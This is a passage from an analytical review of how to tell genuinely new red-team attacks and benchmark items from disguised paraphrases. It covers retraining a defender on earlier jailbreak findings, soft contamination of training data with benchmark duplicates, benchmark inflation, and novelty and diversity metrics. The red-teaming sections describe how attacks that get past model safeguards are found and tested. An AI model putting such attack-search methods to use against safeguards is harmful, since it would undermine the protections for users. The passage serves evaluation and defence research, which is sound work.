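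Because the researchers built the attacks, they have a record of the primitives in each one, and no one has to judge which are present. For attacks that a model writes freely, someone would have to identify the primitives first, which would introduce errors. The formula also weights every primitive equally. Suppose two variants share the primitive that makes them succeed, and each has two ineffective primitives that the other lacks. They share one primitive out of five, so their similarity is only 0.2. This could easily happen, since Timm and colleagues found that some primitives made no difference to success or lowered it. Weighting each primitive by its measured effect would help.

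Timm and colleagues also compared the two search methods over ten combinations of model and field. The expert variants succeeded most on the same combinations as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They infer that the expert improved attacks on known weak points rather than finding different ones. That may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because two unrelated tactics would both do well in a field where a model's safeguards are poor.

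### Retraining the defender

Counts of labels and parts describe the attacks, but a developer usually wants to know whether fixing one finding will fix another. The developer can test this directly by training a copy of the defender on the earlier findings, paired with safe answers, and then trying the later findings on it. A later finding that now fails probably exploits the same weakness as an earlier one, while one that still succeeds exploits something the training didn't fix.

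Both results have other explanations. A model may learn to refuse particular texts but keep the underlying weakness, in which case even a paraphrase of an earlier finding will succeed. The developer should therefore also try new paraphrases of the earlier findings.

| Restatements of earlier findings | Later findings | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly fail | Mostly succeed | The later findings expose something the training didn't cover |
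| Mostly fail | Mostly fail | They share a weakness, or the model has become more cautious in general |
| Mostly succeed | Mostly succeed | The model learned only the particular texts, so the test shows nothing about novelty |
| Mostly succeed | Mostly fail | The later findings were fragile, and almost any retraining might have stopped them |

The developer can detect general caution by sending harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Liu and colleagues tested one safety method that reduced a Llama model's compliance with such requests from 92% to 0.4%. Almost any later finding would fail against a model like that, however new its tactic. A second copy of the model, trained for as long on unrelated material, would show how many findings stop working just because the model has changed. The developer can also include a few findings that people agree use a different tactic. If those fail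 too, the training was too broad for the test to distinguish new tactics from paraphrases.

Several systems already do part of this. *MART* (2023) retrains attacker and defender in alternating rounds and tries new attacks on the updated defender. *ReSI* (2026) keeps only attacks that succeed against the current version of the model. This removes attacks that earlier training already stopped, but an attack can also succeed because it disguises an old tactic better. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that attackers routinely find attacks that work on new models despite adversarial training. Without the restatements, we can't tell whether those attacks use new tactics.

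In the largest example, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, used the weaker half to train GPT-5.6 and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the best case. Many of the held-out attacks therefore probably exploited the same weaknesses as the training attacks, although GPT-5.6's other training may also have helped. The attacks that still worked aren't necessarily new, because the researchers split them by strength and setting. Holding out each tactic in turn would test novelty better.

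Liu and colleagues' experiments offer similar indirect evidence. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded against a Qwen model 74% of the time. Training on a fixed set of attacks lowered this to 51%, and self-play lowered it to 37%. The defender may have learned something from the self-play attacks that the fixed set lacked, and this difference is better evidence of useful variety than the perplexity figures. However, self-play provided 50% more training examples, so a fair comparison would need a larger fixed set.

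The grader's mistakes matter more after retraining, when real successes are rare. Timm and colleagues' automated graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that people judged to be failed attacks, and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If later attacks appear to succeed in 3% of attempts against a retrained model, most of the flagged responses could be grading errors. The developer should read those responses before concluding that the attacker has found a new weakness.

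## Evidence from benchmark construction

The questions in a new benchmark may be disguised paraphrases of the older questions they came from, and a model's training data may contain disguised paraphrases of the benchmark. The second problem can spoil a benchmark even if every question in it needs a different method.

### Searching a model's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues call this second problem *soft contamination*. To measure it, they needed a model with public training data, and they chose Olmo 3. They looked for equivalents of items from four benchmarks: MBPP and CodeForces, which contain programming problems, MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic, which has 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. The search had three steps:

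1. A program embedded 1% of the text from Olmo 3's early training and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. For each benchmark item, it found the 0.1% of texts in each dataset with the highest cosine similarity, then took either the closest 100 or a random 100 of these.
3. For MBPP and CodeForces, one Gemini model judged each pair, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.

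Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each dataset, and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one among their 100 closest. Counting only the single closest match lowered the figures to 90% for MBPP and 28.4% for CodeForces. A developer who checks only the closest match for each test question could therefore miss most of the affected CodeForces problems.

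Spiesberger and colleagues also labelled 190 pairs by hand. The first judge flagged at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled exact or equivalent, and at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It missed more of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case or a part of the training problem (30.4% for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP). They conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds.

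That conclusion is less secure for the share of problems with *at least one* duplicate, because each problem has 100 chances to produce a false alarm. If the judges wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, 63% of problems would gain at least one false duplicate. The first judge correctly rejected all the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but 23 pairs are too few to rule out a 1% error rate. The second judge should have removed many false alarms, though. The share of duplicates also rose from near zero at low similarities to between 60% and 85% above 0.8, which random errors wouldn't produce. So there is good evidence that soft contamination is common, especially for MBPP, where 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, but the exact figure for CodeForces is less certain.

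### What the duplicates look like

A language model then sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by the form of duplication.

| Form | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite question, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training item is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
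| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The last row is the largest for both benchmarks, and B and D would belong there as duplicates of A. In one well-disguised MBPP pair, the test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training problem is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 counts as −1, the first problem becomes the second. A judge that reads both tasks can notice this, and it could also match A with D if the embedding search passes the pair on.

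Word matching is unlikely to find such pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had confirmed, and none removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures slightly understate what word matching can find, since the Olmo team had already filtered its data this way and presumably removed the easy cases.

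*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of Nvidia's models, describes a four-stage filter that, among other checks, compares parts of the texts by embedding similarity. The filter removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the later training data, but these matched 1,808 of the benchmark questions (6.0%). According to the report, embedding similarity can also be high when texts share a style.

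Another option would be a small model trained to recognise duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two on their judges' labels. On a test set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, the MBPP model found 89% of the duplicates, and 98% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. In raw training data, the paper estimates that only about 4 in 10,000 texts duplicate a given MBPP item. At that rate, only about one in twenty flagged texts would be a real duplicate, unless an embedding search had narrowed down the candidates first.

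### Training on half of a benchmark

To test whether duplicates affect scores, the researchers split three of the benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning for the duplicates. Each time, they also tested the model on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned anything broader. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

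| Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR:** none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Same facts, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| Texts with similar embeddings | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic:** none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Paraphrased, with new categories and shuffled clues | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
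| Texts with similar embeddings | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP:** none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| New wording or new code | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Texts with similar embeddings | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on exact copies or rewritten versions of half the mysteries raised accuracy by about 20 points, both on that half and on the other. Training on loosely similar texts hardly helped. Their highest cosine similarity was only about 0.4, and the researchers found no mysteries of this kind among them. The comparison shows that fine-tuning on just any text doesn't produce the gain, but not that the training mysteries had to be duplicates. The gain on the half that wasn't duplicated suggests that they didn't.

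Some of the gain also came from the worked reasoning. In shorter training runs, exact copies raised accuracy to 87.1% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning and to 82.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote it.

The results on ZebraLogic were different. Training on exact copies improved accuracy on both halves, but paraphrases had almost no effect, and the most heavily disguised puzzles lowered accuracy by nearly nine points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that each change moved the puzzles and their worked reasoning further from the originals, until the training no longer carried over. Rewriting errors could also explain the results, since one altered clue can make a grid puzzle unsolvable.

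The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to Olmo 3. Its reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the benchmark's puzzles. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), apparently an earlier version of the paper, gave this figure as 70%. The later version gives 70% or more for the larger grids and the lower figure for the whole benchmark.

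Training on exact copies of half the MBPP questions mostly taught the model the answers to those questions. Rewritten versions helped less on that half but more on the other half, and they also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a related benchmark, by nearly 12 points. The rewritten set included several different solutions to each task, with a comment above each line of code, so the model may have learned more about programming from it than from exact copies.

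Scores on the related benchmarks for MuSR and ZebraLogic stayed flat, but these benchmarks were poor choices. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, the benchmark paired with MuSR, and guessing gives about 24%. A model that scores so close to chance may not show an improvement. The benchmark paired with ZebraLogic asks science questions, so there was little reason to expect logic puzzles to help.

### Held-out questions from the same template

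Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain *shallow generalisation* when it extends to held-out items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their clearest example is MuSR, where training on a paraphrase of a mystery helped the model solve that mystery no more than training on paraphrases of other mysteries did. The model had probably learned the stories' common structure, with two suspects and clues about means, motive and opportunity, rather than who committed each murder.

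This limits what a secret test set can show. Suppose a developer uses one template to write many problems like A, publishes half of them and keeps the rest, including D, secret. A model that trains on A and B may then solve D without having seen it, because the published problems expose the method. A large gap between the halves, like the 14 points after training on exact copies of MBPP, shows that a model has memorised answers. If there is no gap, the model may still have learned only the template. To find out, the developer needs problems with other mechanisms, such as C, or a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting such a benchmark next to the main one.

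A model that learns a template from A and uses it to solve D can really solve problems of that kind, and this isn't cheating. Its score is misleading only when people take it as evidence of general reasoning. The researchers acknowledge the broader objection that developers may reasonably want to train on every common task, so that no user request is unfamiliar. They reply that developers should disclose when they do this, and that even perfect performance on familiar kinds of task may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

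### A more realistic dose

Training only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so in another experiment the researchers mixed them into ordinary data at a rate taken from MBPP. Of the 0.1% of texts closest to a test item, 40% were duplicates, so they estimated that about 4 texts in 10,000 duplicate any given item. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 mysteries. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

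| Model | No duplicates | Exact copies | Rewritten mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

The rewritten mysteries added 10 or 11 points for all three models. The earlier version's abstract gave the gain as 13 to 19 points, although its main text already had the lower figures. For Olmo 3, the gain appeared only late in training. The two runs scored the same after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse.

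This dose is also higher than the word "realistic" suggests. MBPP contains tasks that many programmers have coded for their own purposes, such as computing the volume of a sphere, whereas the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if murder mysteries of this kind were as common in training data as elementary Python exercises. That could happen if developers generated such mysteries in bulk, but it probably doesn't happen by accident.

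### Training close to the test

Developers can also raise a score by generating training data that resembles a benchmark without containing it. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues call this *benchmaxxing* in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*. In controlled experiments on models of several sizes, they found that it can inflate scores as much as training directly on the test set.

Their Inflation Score compares the benchmark with a held-out set that requires similar ability. It measures how much the extra data widens the gap between the two accuracies. Written as a difference, this is

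$$\text{inflation}=(a_{\text{bench}}-a_{\text{held}})_{\text{with}}-(a_{\text{bench}}-a_{\text{held}})_{\text{without}}$$

where $a$ is accuracy, with or without the extra data. Suppose a model scores 50% on both sets without the data, and 70% on the benchmark and 58% on the held-out set with it. The inflation is 12 points, and the other eight points count as real improvement.

The result depends heavily on the held-out set. If we apply the formula to the MuSR experiment with exact copies, using the other half of MuSR as the held-out set, the inflation is less than one point. With TrueDetective as the held-out set, the inflation is about 22 points, although that test is too hard for Olmo 3 to be a fair match. A held-out set from the same template would hide most of the effect the score is meant to detect.

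The researchers also built Factory-GSM, which rewrites the school mathematics problems of GSM8K with new surface contexts but the same solution structure. Its items are deliberately disguised paraphrases, as D is of A. Benchmaxxed models did substantially worse on them, so their learning was partly tied to the original surface. On MuSR, the gains did carry over to new stories, likely in part because those stories came from the same generator and kept its format and style. The Factory-GSM result also means that a training item can share a test item's mechanism and still not prepare a model for every version of it.

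Thankaraj and colleagues found that gradient similarity detected this kind of training better than embedding-based decontamination did, though imperfectly. This fits the evidence that gradients reflect the solution method more closely than embeddings do. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) gives another reason to distrust embedding distance. In that study, training on synthetic text improved a small model's performance on GSM8K, and the gains were nearly the same whether the text's highest cosine similarity to any GSM8K question was above or below 0.35. Either closeness to the benchmark contributed little to the improvement, or cosine similarity failed to measure the kind of closeness that mattered.

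Thankaraj and colleagues report similar patterns in an audit of 46 publicly available models. More recent models show signs of the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites MaxxBench, a test on which high scores on familiar tasks dropped sharply when the requirements or starting code changed slightly. The paper distinguishes this from *benchleaking*, in which the model has been exposed to the content of the test itself. In one case, when the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a music task, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the task never mentioned them. A drop in score on altered tasks can have several causes, but it is hard to explain how a model could produce those details without having seen them somewhere.

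### Measuring a new benchmark's distance from its seeds

*SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic bibliographic records, argues that writing new questions is a weaker defence against contamination than it looks. It cites GSM1k, a new test built to match an older one, on which accuracy was up to eight points lower. The *SHELF* records are newer than the models tested, but the paper claims only that this protects against direct overlap. A model could still have trained on records that work the same way.

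Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, try to measure how new their questions are. They used GPT-4o to write Python problems from MBPP and LeetCode seeds, then embedded the problem statements. Their novelty score estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$\text{novelty}\approx\frac{d}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i}+\ln\frac{n}{m-1}$$

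Here $n$ is the number of seeds, $m$ is the number of new problems, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the compressed embeddings. For new problem $i$, $\nu_i$ is the distance to a nearby seed (the fourth nearest in most tests), and $\rho_i$ is the distance to the neighbour of the same rank among the other new problems. The score is high when the new problems lie far from the seeds and close to one another.

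Because of the second condition, a generator could raise its novelty score by writing the theatre problem a hundred times. If all the distances between new problems halve while their distances to the seeds stay the same, novelty rises by $d\ln 2$, or 6.9 with ten dimensions. Garg and colleagues also report a diversity score, which estimates the entropy of the embeddings and would fall by the same 6.9 in this case, so neither score is very informative on its own.

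These measures couldn't have caught B and D. Both scores use only embeddings of the statements, so moving a problem from a farm to a theatre counts as novelty. When the procedure alters a seed, GPT-4o writes an easier, an equally hard and a harder version, and a program keeps the two least similar to the seed and to earlier output. If the seed were A and the three versions were B, C and D, the program could easily drop the wrong one, C, because it is set on the same farm as A.

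Another of their checks comes closer. They had a smaller model assign each problem up to three topics from LeetCode's list, which includes some methods, such as dynamic programming. The share of problems using a given topic rose for most topics. A label like this for "two kinds, two totals" would group A, B and D together, but many topics on such a list are too broad to separate one method from another.

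### How quality filters favour familiar problems

GPT-4o also writes a solution and test cases for each new problem. A program runs them and returns any errors, and the model tries again. If the solution still fails, the problem is left out of the final benchmark. This works well for correctness, since people checked 100 problems from each dataset and found 96% to 98% fully correct.

But the final benchmarks were less novel than the unfiltered output. Garg and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, because the more unusual problems are harder for the model to solve. The effect could be large, since the filter removed many problems. The published percentages fit final sets of 539 out of 1,002 problems for one group with MBPP seeds and only 163 out of 997 for one with LeetCode seeds. (The paper's caption describes 539 and 163 as the numbers removed, but the test scores are possible only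 if they are the numbers kept.)

Checking generated problems with the same model that wrote them can favour paraphrases. A paraphrase is easier to write correctly and probably resembles problems the model has seen solved, so it is more likely to pass. A problem that needs a new method can fail because it is flawed or because the model can't solve it, and the filter rejects it either way. However, InfoSynth's novelty scores measure only the distance between problem statements, so their fall after filtering doesn't prove that the filter removed new methods. A developer could test this by labelling the methods in a sample of accepted and rejected problems. Having a stronger model attempt the rejected problems would also recover some sound ones.

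The evidence on choosing the least similar versions is mixed. According to the paper's text, this improved both novelty and diversity, but according to its chart captions, diversity rose and novelty fell. Choosing these versions also made the MBPP-based problems easier, raising o4-mini's score from 70% to 77%. Garg and colleagues suggest that the generator struggles to write difficult problems that are conceptually far from the seeds.

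### Comparing the actions that a task requires

The mechanism is easier to see in tests for AI agents. An agent works by calling tools, such as a flight search or a file editor, and the test usually records the correct sequence of calls. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) compares synthetic tests of this kind with real ones on three properties: *validity* (whether the recorded calls and outputs accomplish the task), *fidelity* (how closely the synthetic set resembles the real one) and *diversity*.

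For diversity, they compute separate Vendi scores for the instructions and the tool calls. The first uses cosine similarity between embeddings. For the second, the similarity of two sequences $F_i$ and $F_j$, with $q_i$ and $q_j$ calls, is

$$K_{ij}=1-\frac{\text{edits}(F_i,F_j)}{\max(q_i,q_j)}$$

where the numerator is the smallest number of calls that one must add, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. If an agent solved A, B and D with a calculator, it could use the same multiplication, subtractions and division each time. The sequences would match if the comparison ignored the numbers entered, so the tool-call score could catch both paraphrases while the instruction score missed them. The match would be weaker if the inputs counted too, or if the agent solved D in another way.

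One experiment shows how far the two scores can diverge. Wang and colleagues hid some of the words in existing instructions, then had a model fill the gaps and a small Llama model write new tool calls. The table shows results for BFCL, which has 200 tasks such as file operations and travel booking, and T1, which has 225 requests for tourist recommendations. The last column is the exponential of the published entropy, which gives an effective number of combinations.

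| Share of words hidden | BFCL, instruction Vendi | BFCL, tool-call Vendi | T1, instruction Vendi | T1, effective combinations of city and attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.7 | 118.1 | 10.8 | 67 |
| 50% | 30.6 | 88.6 | 14.9 | 68 |
| 90% | 37.6 | 65.8 | 25.0 | 13 |

On BFCL, the instructions became more varied but the actions became less varied. On T1, the requests' embedding score more than doubled and the tool calls became more varied, but the requests covered far fewer combinations of city and attraction. A developer who looked only at the instruction scores would have chosen the last row both times.

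The tool-call score may also have fallen because the Llama model wrote poor calls for strange instructions. In a separate BFCL run, the instructions were practically the same as the originals, but the score was 52 instead of the original 114, presumably because the Llama model had written the calls. Comparing actions requires the actions to be correct, which a judge usually checks. On 100 T1 samples, the judge's verdicts agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.61.

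Wang and colleagues' case study shows why validity matters when only the surface wording changes. They took a version of T1 with too few requests for some types of attraction and replaced keywords, so that a request for art attractions became one for sporting attractions. The combined diversity score rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82. In some conversations, the assistant still offered museums or concerts in response to the request for sporting attractions. Having GPT-4o-mini write new conversations raised diversity to 0.70 and kept validity at 0.99.

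Fidelity conflicts with novelty. A synthetic set made entirely of good paraphrases would require the same tools in the same order as the real tasks, so it would score well on those fidelity measures. That suits a company that wants to replace private customer requests with harmless equivalents. But finding failures that existing tests miss requires tasks that call for different actions, and a very high fidelity score suggests the set may have too few of them.
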